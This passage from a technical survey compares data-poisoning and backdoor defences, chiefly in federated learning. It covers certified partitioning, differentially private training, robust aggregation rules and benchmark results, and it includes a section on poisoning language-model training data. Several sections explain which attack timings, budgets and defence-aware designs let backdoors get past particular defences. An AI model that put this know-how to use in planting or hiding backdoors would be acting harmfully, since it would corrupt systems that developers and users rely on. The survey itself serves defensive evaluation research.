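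The certificate places no limit on the attacker's knowledge. The attacker may know the data, the hash and the training code, choose which pieces to poison, and set inputs and labels freely. But the defender must control the training process closely. The piece an example is assigned to must depend only on that example. Levine and Feizi also sort the data and fix the random seeds so that a change to one piece can't affect models trained on the others.

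A developer can use the certificate without having a clean copy of the data. If the actual training set differs from the clean one by at most $k$ changes, the model gives the same answer it would have given after clean training. The certificate doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

The drawback is that each model is trained on little data. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 images of digits into 1,200 pieces, or about 50 images each. Single models were 77% accurate and the vote was 95.9% accurate. Half of the test images were certified against at least 448 changes. Results were much worse on small photographs. With 50 pieces, accuracy was 70.2% and the median certificate was nine changes. With 250 pieces, these fell to 55.7% and five, although the largest possible certificate rose from 25 to 125.

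A defence that assumes a weaker attacker can give much larger certificates. If an attacker can only flip labels, every model can safely learn from all the images and use labels only from its own piece of the data. For the photographs, this version had a median certificate of 392 label flips and an accuracy of 89%, but it offers no protection against an attacker who changes an image.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such certificates also cover backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. The developer would have to compute the certificate for the input with the trigger. Related methods let models share training examples. Bagging draws random subsets and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic)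 Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each example in a fixed number of models and keeps the guarantee deterministic.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $r$ clean examples to learn, no defence with $N$ training examples can withstand much more than $N/r$ poisoned ones. If this is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

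### Differential privacy and gradient shaping

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. A randomised training algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Applying this bound $k$ times shows that changing $k$ examples changes the probability by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This property is called group privacy, and *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses it to cover attacks with several poisoned examples.

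*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) turns this into a limit on the attacker. Let $J$ be the average of some non-negative cost that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants. Then

$$J(\text{poisoned data}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\, J(\text{clean data})$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten poisoned examples can't reduce the cost below 37% of its original value, but with 100 examples the limit falls to 0.005%, which is almost no protection. To keep the limit at 37% against Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, a developer would need $\varepsilon = 0.004$, and smaller values generally require more noise. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the data and the algorithm, but it requires that they can't predict the noise, so someone who controls the random number generator could get around it.

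The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, which shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length and then adds noise. Hong and colleagues used it as a defence against poisoning, which they call gradient shaping. They had found that poisoned examples' gradients tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. They assume an attacker who knows the model and can add data at the start of training or at a later update, but can't change the training procedure.

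DP-SGD halved the damage from random label flips and stopped a targeted attack that used one poisoned example. Attackers who could use several poisoned examples needed more of them to succeed. DP-SGD did little against one strong untargeted attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic. It often helped even with settings too weak to give meaningful privacy, so the formula above can't explain those results.

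Federated learning has a similar variant, "weak" differential privacy, which combines norm bounding with a little noise. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) notes that $r$ rounds with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$ each use up $r\varepsilon$ in total, which soon becomes too large for a useful privacy guarantee. Goldblum and colleagues warn that attackers who tamper with data before a system adds privacy noise can use the noise to hide their changes.

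### Knowing how many clients are hostile

Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all need the server to supply an upper limit on the number of hostile clients. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as hard to know in practice. Its method instead groups clients by the similarity of their updates. If it finds more than one group, it divides the clients into two and flags the smaller one. The server doesn't have to supply a number, but the method still assumes that hostile clients are in the minority. If six of ten clients in a round were hostile and sent similar updates, it would flag the honest ones.

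Even a server that knows the total number of hostile clients may not know how many it has picked in a given round. With ten clients per round, Krum's condition allows at most three hostile ones. If ten of 100 clients are hostile and the server picks at random, it picks four or more in only 0.8% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, though, there is a 56% chance that this happens at least once. Later honest training may repair the damage, but Krum's proof no longer covers the whole run.

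### When the server can't see the updates

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust all require access to individual updates. Federated systems often use secure aggregation to hide these from the server, because an update can reveal private data. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret number, say 17. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. The server gets the right total but can't read either update, so it can't sort them or measure the distances between them.

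Chen and colleagues list nine industrial platforms in their study of federated learning in practice. Four offer secure aggregation, and two offer a robust rule such as Krum. IBM's platform offers both, but an operator may not be able to use them together.

Norm bounding is the easiest of these defences to use while keeping clients' updates secret, because the server can check each client separately. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the threshold without revealing them, though in 2019 they considered efficient methods an open problem. *ByzSFL* (2025) also notes that encryption complicates even a simple check on an update's size.

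Rules that compare clients' updates need a more complex setup. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between several servers and multiplies all the encrypted updates by the same secret number. If that number is 7, the updates 0.9, 1.0 and −19.2 become 6.3, 7.0 and −134.4. This preserves the order of the updates and the ranking of the distances between them, so the servers can run the trimmed mean or Krum without seeing the true values. Privacy holds as long as at least one server is honest.

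In *SLVR* (2025), a group of parties checks clients' updates while keeping them secret. They test each client's model on data from randomly chosen other clients, combine the results with a trimmed mean, and reject updates whose norm is too large. The clients' test data replaces the clean dataset that FLTrust needs, but enough of the clients supplying it must be honest.

All of these rules also assume that whoever applies them does so honestly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) assumes an attacker who may control the server as well as some clients, and has the server prove that it applied the published rule to every valid update. The proof protects the model from a dishonest server, but it doesn't protect the clients' privacy, because the server still sees their updates in plain form.

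### Language-model training data

Partitioning would be highly impractical for pretraining. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents requires a gap of 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models that all agree. If the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, were split 500 ways, each part would be enough to train a model of only about 26 million parameters. A certificate also covers only one prediction, and a language model makes a new prediction for every token it generates.

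Developers can instead screen or rewrite the data, but attacks from 2025 and 2026 have violated the assumptions behind several such defences. Paraphrasing assumes that poison depends on exact wording, but Draganov and colleagues' poison didn't. Screening assumes that the attacker can't rehearse the attack, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues could. Developers can also test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone. This assumes that poison works without other data, but Clarke and colleagues' number lists didn't work on their own.

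A developer who trains a model further on clean data assumes that this data covers the behaviour the attacker planted. They also assume that the attacker hasn't designed the backdoor to survive further training, as the attacker in Zhan and colleagues' work did. Whether this defence works therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as their access.

### Can "$m$ of $n$ updates" be compared with "$k$ examples"?

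Suppose Defence 1 is a robust rule that tolerates $m$ corrupted updates out of $n$ in each round, and Defence 2 certifies a prediction against $k$ inserted or deleted examples. We can't directly compare $m/n$ with $k$ as a share of the training set, because the first limits corrupted updates per round and the second limits changes to the training examples.

A corrupted update can take any value, including one that no training data could produce, so it cannot in general be converted into a number of changed examples. One changed example may corrupt a client's update slightly or greatly, and Defence 1 counts the client as corrupted either way. Defence 1's limit applies to each round separately, while Defence 2 has one limit for the whole training set. With $m = 25$ and $n = 100$, Defence 1 would allow a different 25 clients to be hostile in each of four rounds, so all 100 could take part in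 the attack. The guarantees also differ, since Defence 1 limits the error in the model and Defence 2 keeps one answer the same.

A conversion is possible under these assumptions:

- Each client has at most $s$ examples, and no example belongs to two clients.
- The attacker changes only data, and every client's software computes updates honestly from it.
- All clients take part in every round, and the attacker's clients stay the same throughout.
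- The error that Defence 1 permits is too small to change the prediction in question.

Take 100 hospitals with 20 patient records each. Defence 1 tolerates 30 corrupted updates out of 100, and Defence 2, which trains on the pooled records, has a certificate of 200 changes. An attacker who replaces all the records at one hospital makes 20 deletions and 20 insertions, or 40 changes. More generally, Defence 2 covers

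$$\left\lfloor \frac{k}{2s} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{200}{40} \right\rfloor = 5$$

fully corrupted hospitals, while Defence 1 covers 30. But if the attacker can replace only one record at each hospital, each hospital takes up just two changes. Defence 2 then covers all 100 hospitals, and Defence 1 still covers 30.

| What the attacker can do at each hospital reached | Hospitals covered by Defence 1 | Hospitals covered by Defence 2 |
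|---|---|---|
| Replace all 20 records | 30 | 5 |
| Replace one record | 30 | 100 |

So neither defence is better until someone specifies how the changes are spread.

The last assumption on the list needs checking for each prediction. Suppose the model labels a patient "ill" if its score is above 0.5, and attacks within Defence 1's limit can move the score by at most 0.2. A patient who scores 0.75 without an attack keeps the label, because the score can't fall below 0.55. A patient who scores 0.6 isn't guaranteed to keep it, even if the attack is within the limit, because the score could fall to 0.4.

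### The defences and the five axes

In the table, a dash means the paper doesn't specify the point. "Any" includes cases where the paper doesn't discuss the point but its proof covers every possibility. The last column lists what the defender needs.

| Defence | Access | Budget | Knowledge | Coordination | Timing | Defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (Blanchard and colleagues) | Any update | $2m + 2 < n$ | Rule and all updates | Full | Every round | Limit on $m$; individual updates; similar honest data |
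| Median (Yin and colleagues) | Any update | Under half, minus an allowance for chance | All data and the algorithm | Full | Every round | Individual updates; similar honest data |
| Trimmed mean (Yin and colleagues) | Any update | Up to the share trimmed at each end | All data and the algorithm | Full | Every round | Limit on $m$; individual updates; similar honest data |
| Norm bounding (Sun and colleagues) | Any update | No proven limit; tested at 0.33% and 3.3% of clients | Threshold and some similar data | Shared attack within a round | Random rounds or fixed intervals | Threshold; each update, or proof of its length |
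| FLTrust (Cao and colleagues) | Any update | Any number of clients | Everything | Full | Every round | Clean root data; individual updates |
| De-Pois (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | Inputs, labels or both | Usually under 30% of examples | Full, or similar data only | – | – | Some trusted examples |
| Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi) | Insertions and deletions | $k$, set by the vote gap | Any | Any | Before training | Control of training; many models |
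| Label-flip version (Levine and Feizi) | Labels only | $k$ flips, set by the vote gap | Any | Any | Before training | Trusted inputs; control of training |
| Differentially private training (*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*) | Changes to examples | $k$, with protection falling as $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ | Any, except the noise | Any | Before training | Control of training; secret noise |
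| Gradient shaping (Hong and colleagues) | Added examples | No proven limit | White-box | – | Start of training or a later update | Control of training |

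## Do defences keep their ranking when the assumed attacker changes?

Defences often change rank when the assumed attacker changes. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested one backdoor against eight ways of combining clients' updates. When hostile clients attacked every time the server picked them, the backdoor worked 5% of the time with Krum and 83% with the trimmed mean. When they attacked in a single round with greatly enlarged updates, it worked 76% of the time with Krum and 1% with the trimmed mean.

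### Many small pushes or one large one

The repeated attack began once the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round. Ten of the 100 clients were hostile and didn't know which rule the server used. They poisoned 20 of every 64 images they trained on. The table gives the backdoor's percentage success rate on small photographs.

| Server's rule | Repeated attack, average of last 30 rounds | Repeated attack, highest round | Single enlarged attack |
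|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 70.5 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Norm bounding | 48.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In the repeated attack, each hostile update stays close to the honest ones, so the trimmed mean has no extreme values to discard. The trimmed mean easily removes enlarged updates, but these lie close to one another, and Krum tends to choose one of them because it selects an update with close neighbours.

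The reversal didn't occur on handwritten characters, where Krum kept this backdoor's success rate below 1% under both attack timings. Krum failed there against a different backdoor attack that poisons the model with rare examples. That attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with Krum and 91.6% with plain averaging.

The choice of measurement can also change how defences rank. With the robust learning rate, which reverses the change to any weight on which too few clients agree, the backdoor worked every time in at least one round, and an operator might have released the model from that round. The defence still looks safe if judged by its average over the last 30 rounds. Plain averaging looks better than the trimmed mean during the attack, but afterwards the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging and for only 20 with the trimmed mean. The server's step size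 may explain some of this, since Dao and colleagues found that backdoors take hold and fade more slowly when the steps are smaller.

There was almost no difference between the aggregation rules against one attack, in which the attacker uses the shared model to optimise the trigger pattern. On photographs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against every rule except the robust learning rate, where it succeeded 60.8% of the time. But the trigger already caused misclassifications up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. To that extent it is an evasion attack, which no aggregation rule can be expected to stop.

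The same experiments help explain why researchers disagree about splitting a trigger between clients. With plain averaging and the same total number of trigger pixels, the split trigger worked 37.8% of the time on photographs, compared with 58.2% for a single trigger. It hardly worked on handwriting. When Dao and colleagues had the attackers take part in the same rounds, as the original experiments had, the split trigger succeeded more often and lasted longer. Attackers who split a trigger therefore need the server to select them for the same rounds, in addition to agreeing on the pieces in advance.

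### Ruining a model or planting a backdoor

The largest comparison so far is *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They used two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing data among clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round.

Their untargeted attacks alter updates to reduce accuracy. Their targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, poison data and sometimes alter updates too. The table averages results over the attacks in each group. Higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate indicate a better defence.

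| Server's rule | Digits: accuracy under untargeted attack | Digits: success of targeted attacks | Photographs: accuracy under untargeted attack | Photographs: success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 32.5% | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
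| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% | 67.4% | 17.9% |

On digits, norm bounding ranked third of 18 rules (counting plain averaging) against untargeted attacks but 15th against targeted ones. Krum ranked 15th against untargeted attacks and fourth against targeted ones. Both Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks.

FLAME had the most stable ranking, between second and fifth in all four columns. It groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise. FLTrust came first in three columns but only eighth in the fourth, targeted attacks on photographs, which had results for 16 rules. Its server also holds clean data, an advantage most of its rivals lacked. Dao and colleagues assume a server without clean data, so FLTrust doesn't qualify for their benchmark.

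We can't tell from these figures whether the attackers' access or their goal caused the reversals, because the two changed together. The attackers who wrote false updates wanted to ruin the model, while those who poisoned data wanted it to give particular wrong answers. Dao and colleagues' result is clearer evidence about the effect of capability, because the attacker wanted the same backdoor under both timings.

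The averages also don't account for the attacker's choice of method. Suppose one rule keeps accuracy at 90%, 90% and 30% against three attacks, and another keeps it at 65% against each. The first has the better average, 70% compared with 65%. But an attacker who can run all three will use the third against the first rule, which leaves its accuracy 35 percentage points below the second's.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the attacker's budget, raising the share of hostile clients from 10% to 48%. Under untargeted attack, average accuracy on digits fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but by only about one point with FLTrust and with DnC, which removes the updates lying furthest along the main direction in which updates differ. Most of the gap between these defences appeared only when the hostile share exceeded 10%.

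The ranking of defences can change with the clients' data, even when the attacker stays the same. With one training algorithm under untargeted attack, when all clients held similar data, the median kept accuracy on digits at 91.9%, compared with 82.6% for norm bounding. When clients held different mixtures of digits, norm bounding did better, with 61.8% accuracy to the median's 52.3%.

The two benchmarks give very different results for FLAME. On photographs, Dao and colleagues' fixed-trigger backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time against it, whereas targeted attacks averaged 17.9% success in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Dao and colleagues started the attack after the model had converged and let the server pick clients at random, while Zhang and colleagues had every client take part throughout and included weaker attacks in their average. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

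### Attacks change places too

Researchers had already met this problem in ordinary training on one central dataset. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran standard tests of six attacks on image classifiers. In the tests on small photographs (CIFAR-10), the attacker could alter 1% of the training images, up to a small fixed limit per pixel.

In those tests, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the victim fine-tuned a model that the attacker had a copy of, but only 8.5% of the time against models the attacker hadn't seen. When the victim trained from scratch, it succeeded 2.3% of the time, while a different attack, Witches' Brew, reached 26%. Even a filter that did nothing would look excellent if tested against Bullseye Polytope in that last setting, because the attack rarely succeeds there anyway.

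Against models the attacker hadn't seen, the attacks scored between 6.5% and 9.5%. With 100 trials per test, differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the result shows that Bullseye Polytope lost its lead but not which attack did best.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also reproduced four attacks under their original test conditions and then changed one detail at a time. The standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of the Convex Polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Feature collision succeeded 7% of the time when the attacker knew the target photograph only in mirror image. Some "clean-label" images were so distorted that a reviewer would have noticed them.

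*Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* found no consistent trend when it held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Two attacks swapped rank as the set grew. The paper concluded that a percentage alone is a poor basis for comparing attacks, five years before Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models.

### Very few hostile clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues' 2021 study asked what happens when the attacker controls a realistic share of a phone network. It covers only untargeted attacks. With plain averaging, they reported these accuracies:

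| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Customers' purchases (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These come from the paper's introduction, and its results section gives a different order for handwriting. In either version the model still trains.

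The attacker in these tests rarely takes part in training. On the handwriting task, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds, so an attacker with 0.01% of clients would take part about two and a half times on average over the whole run. The photograph task had only 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client, so the figure is presumably a rate of participation.

With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were hostile. Norm bounding did as well as the other two and needs much less computation. It measures the length of each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair. With 5,000 updates in a round, Multi-Krum calculates about 12.5 million distances.

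But the three rules don't perform equally well when the attacker changes. With 10% of clients hostile, attacks on the handwriting task did more damage under the trimmed mean than under norm bounding, although the trimmed mean's proof should cover that share. In a longer attack, with 0.1% of clients sending false updates over 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing, while norm bounding lost up to five points. The finding that norm bounding is good enough therefore holds when few clients are hostile and the run is of ordinary length.

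It doesn't extend to backdoors either. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, although it has almost no effect as an untargeted attack on an undefended system. In the photograph tests above, norm bounding left a repeated backdoor working about half the time.

### Uneven clients and unsteady attacks

Chen and colleagues studied backdoors in a similar way to how Shejwalkar and colleagues had studied untargeted attacks. In March 2026 they released TFLlib, a test system covering images, text and tables of records. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round, and between 1% and 10% of the clients were hostile. Clients had similar data, devices and connections in the "ideal" version, while in the "practical" version these varied and some updates never arrived. The server used plain averaging in both, so the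 results rank attacks but don't directly compare defences.

In the ideal version, several attacks came close to complete success on many of the datasets. The practical version weakened the attacks most on tabular data. The split trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates on hospital records at every hostile share from 1% to 10%, but a backdoor built on rare inputs remained effective. Model replacement largely failed on purchase records. The split trigger did well on them at one hostile share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed there too, which would have alerted the operator. Several attacks still worked on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

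Adding hostile clients didn't always make the attack stronger, which fits the earlier point that a larger budget helps only an attacker who uses it well.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses partly to random participation. However, their two versions differ in data, devices and connections, so the comparison reflects uneven clients more than how often attackers take part. They also bar attackers from enlarging updates because, they argue, this damages the model too visibly. Model replacement depends on enlarging updates, so it may have performed poorly because of this restriction.

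Their measurements are useful whatever one thinks of the realism. Many papers report a backdoor's success rate in the final round. Chen and colleagues average it over the last tenth of training and also report how much it varies. If $R$ is that set of rounds and $s_t$ is the success rate in round $t$, then

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R} s_t, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}(s_t-\bar{s})^2}$$

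Suppose one attack succeeds 60% of the time in each of the last 50 rounds, and another alternates between 20% and 100%, finishing on 100%. Both average 60%, but their standard deviations are 0 and 40 percentage points. A paper that reported only the final round would give 60% for the first and 100% for the second.

They calculate the same two numbers for the model's ordinary accuracy, which shows how much visible damage the attack does. For untargeted attacks, they propose measuring the loss of accuracy over the same rounds.

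A spread in results between rounds makes an attack unreliable for the attacker, but an operator who releases one version of the model may still release one on which the attack worked well. Chen and colleagues don't stress this risk. Because of it, results should include the highest round as well as the average, as they do in Dao and colleagues' tests.

### Attackers who know the defence

Krum's 5% rate in the opening example is for an attacker who didn't know that the server used Krum. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven defences, including Krum, against backdoors designed with full information about each defence. It used the same photographs and type of network as Dao and colleagues. Most defences failed against one or two hostile clients out of 20.

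That is 5% to 10% of clients, no more than the share in Dao and colleagues' tests, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. Combining defences didn't necessarily help. Many combinations join two methods of the same type, and an attacker who knows both can use the weakness they share.

A comparison that leaves out attackers who tailor their attacks to each defence may mainly favour defences that few people have studied. A new rule can look better than an old one because researchers have spent years designing attacks on the old one.

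### Realistic attackers or worst cases?

Shejwalkar and colleagues want researchers to test the attackers that operators are likely to face. They argue that studies assuming 20% or more of clients are hostile lead operators towards elaborate defences against a threat that hardly exists. Chen and colleagues likewise advise operators to check the assumptions behind a published attack before using its success rate as a measure of their own risk.

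The best support for this view is how much strong defences reduce accuracy. On the photograph task with no attacker present, Shejwalkar and colleagues list 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging and 74.2% and 64.1% for two certified defences. The attacks they consider realistic reduced the accuracy of an undefended server by 1.5 and 3.7 points. On those figures, an operator would lose far more accuracy by using a certified defence than by leaving the server undefended against these attacks, and would lose it whether or not anyone attacked.

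Others reply that calling an attacker "realistic" means predicting what attackers will be able to do, and such predictions go out of date. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with 250 documents, when researchers had assumed that poisoning one required a fixed share of its training data. Anyone who had dismissed the attack as impractical on that assumption would have been wrong.

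Something similar may happen with phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limit on cost, which malware that needs no control server might lower. Mouri and colleagues point to Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware that spread for other purposes. These show that malware can reach many phones quietly, but not that it could reach 5% of the users of one particular app.

Researchers who want realistic assumptions also disagree about what share of clients an attacker could control. Chen and colleagues call 1% to 10% practical, and Dao and colleagues use 10% in a benchmark they present as realistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues set the limit for false updates at 0.01%, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower. A defence could pass a test at one of these levels and fail at another.

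The realists can reasonably reply that worst-case proofs also rely on forecasts. Krum's proof, for instance, assumes that honest clients have similar data, which is already false when the clients are phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues can also point out that the trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding at a share of hostile clients that its proof was supposed to cover.

Much of the dispute goes away if researchers test a range of attackers instead of one. Suppose a paper reports the damage when the attacker controls 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of clients. An operator who believes today's limit is 0.01% can use the first result, and can turn to the others if cheaper malware raises that limit. The estimate of what is realistic then determines which result the operator uses, and the experiment is still useful if that estimate is wrong.

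Testing a defence across a range of attacker budgets can't cover attacks that nobody has invented, so proofs remain valuable. This gap matters more when the defender can't easily change the defence later. The operator of a keyboard app can switch to another aggregation rule and retrain, so evidence about current attackers may be enough. A company that publishes pretrained weights can't recall the copies other people have built on, so it has more reason to seek a guarantee that will still hold in several years.

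### What a paper has to report

A paper has to place its attacker on all five axes before its defence can be compared with others, and many don't. Dao and colleagues found that studies of federated backdoors differ in the number of attackers, how much each one poisons, how often the server picks them and whether hostile clients train on the same data. The last difference affected how well Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to last, worked.

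| Axis | What to report | A result that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of inputs, labels, updates, code or weights, including whether the attacker can enlarge updates | The backdoor's 76% success rate with Krum when hostile clients enlarged their updates |
| Budget | Number and share of poisoned examples or clients, the size of each change, and the size of the whole dataset or network | Two attacks swapping places at a constant 1% poisoned |
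| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, the data, the target and the defence's settings | Bullseye Polytope's fall from 85% to 8.5% |
| Coordination | What hostile clients share, and whether they can act in the same round | The split trigger's weakness under random selection |
| Timing | When the attack starts, how many rounds it lasts, how the server picks clients, and how long training continues afterwards | Norm bounding's loss over 5,000 rounds |

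A paper comparing defences also has to state the attacker's goal and what information and data the defender is given. In Dao and colleagues' tests of methods that detect hostile updates, Multi-Krum performed best, but the server knew exactly how many hostile clients were in each round. FLTrust needs clean data. If one defence gets this kind of help and another doesn't, the comparison partly measures the effect of that help. The same table should also show accuracy without an attack and how much computation each defence needs.

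The next step is a sweep, which repeats the test with different attackers. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because four values on each of five axes make 4⁵ = 1,024 attackers for every defence. Starting from one attacker and changing one axis at a time takes only 16, but misses effects that appear only when two axes change together. The split trigger, for example, gained from a shared plan only when the attackers also acted together. A sensible compromise is to vary budget, timing and knowledge of the defence separately, then test the few pairs of axes that the defence's design suggests may interact.

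Each point in the sweep needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference between defences from chance. If two defences each let an attack through half the time, and researchers test each one 100 times, chance alone typically produces a gap of about seven percentage points. A five-point difference in such a test therefore doesn't justify ranking one defence above the other.

The last requirement is a defence-aware attack. Running the same attack against both defences favours whichever one the attack's designer didn't have in mind, so a fair comparison should keep the attacker's limits the same but let the attack differ. Against norm bounding, for example, the attacker should know the threshold and send updates that just meet it, while against Krum the same attacker should look for the most harmful update that Krum will still select. Researchers should spend similar effort on each attack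 and report how many versions they tried.

They should also publish the code, because mistakes in it can change the result. Dao and colleagues found that the original program for one backdoor allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and fixing this made the attack much weaker. An error in another attack's code had seriously impaired the defence that the attack was supposed to beat.
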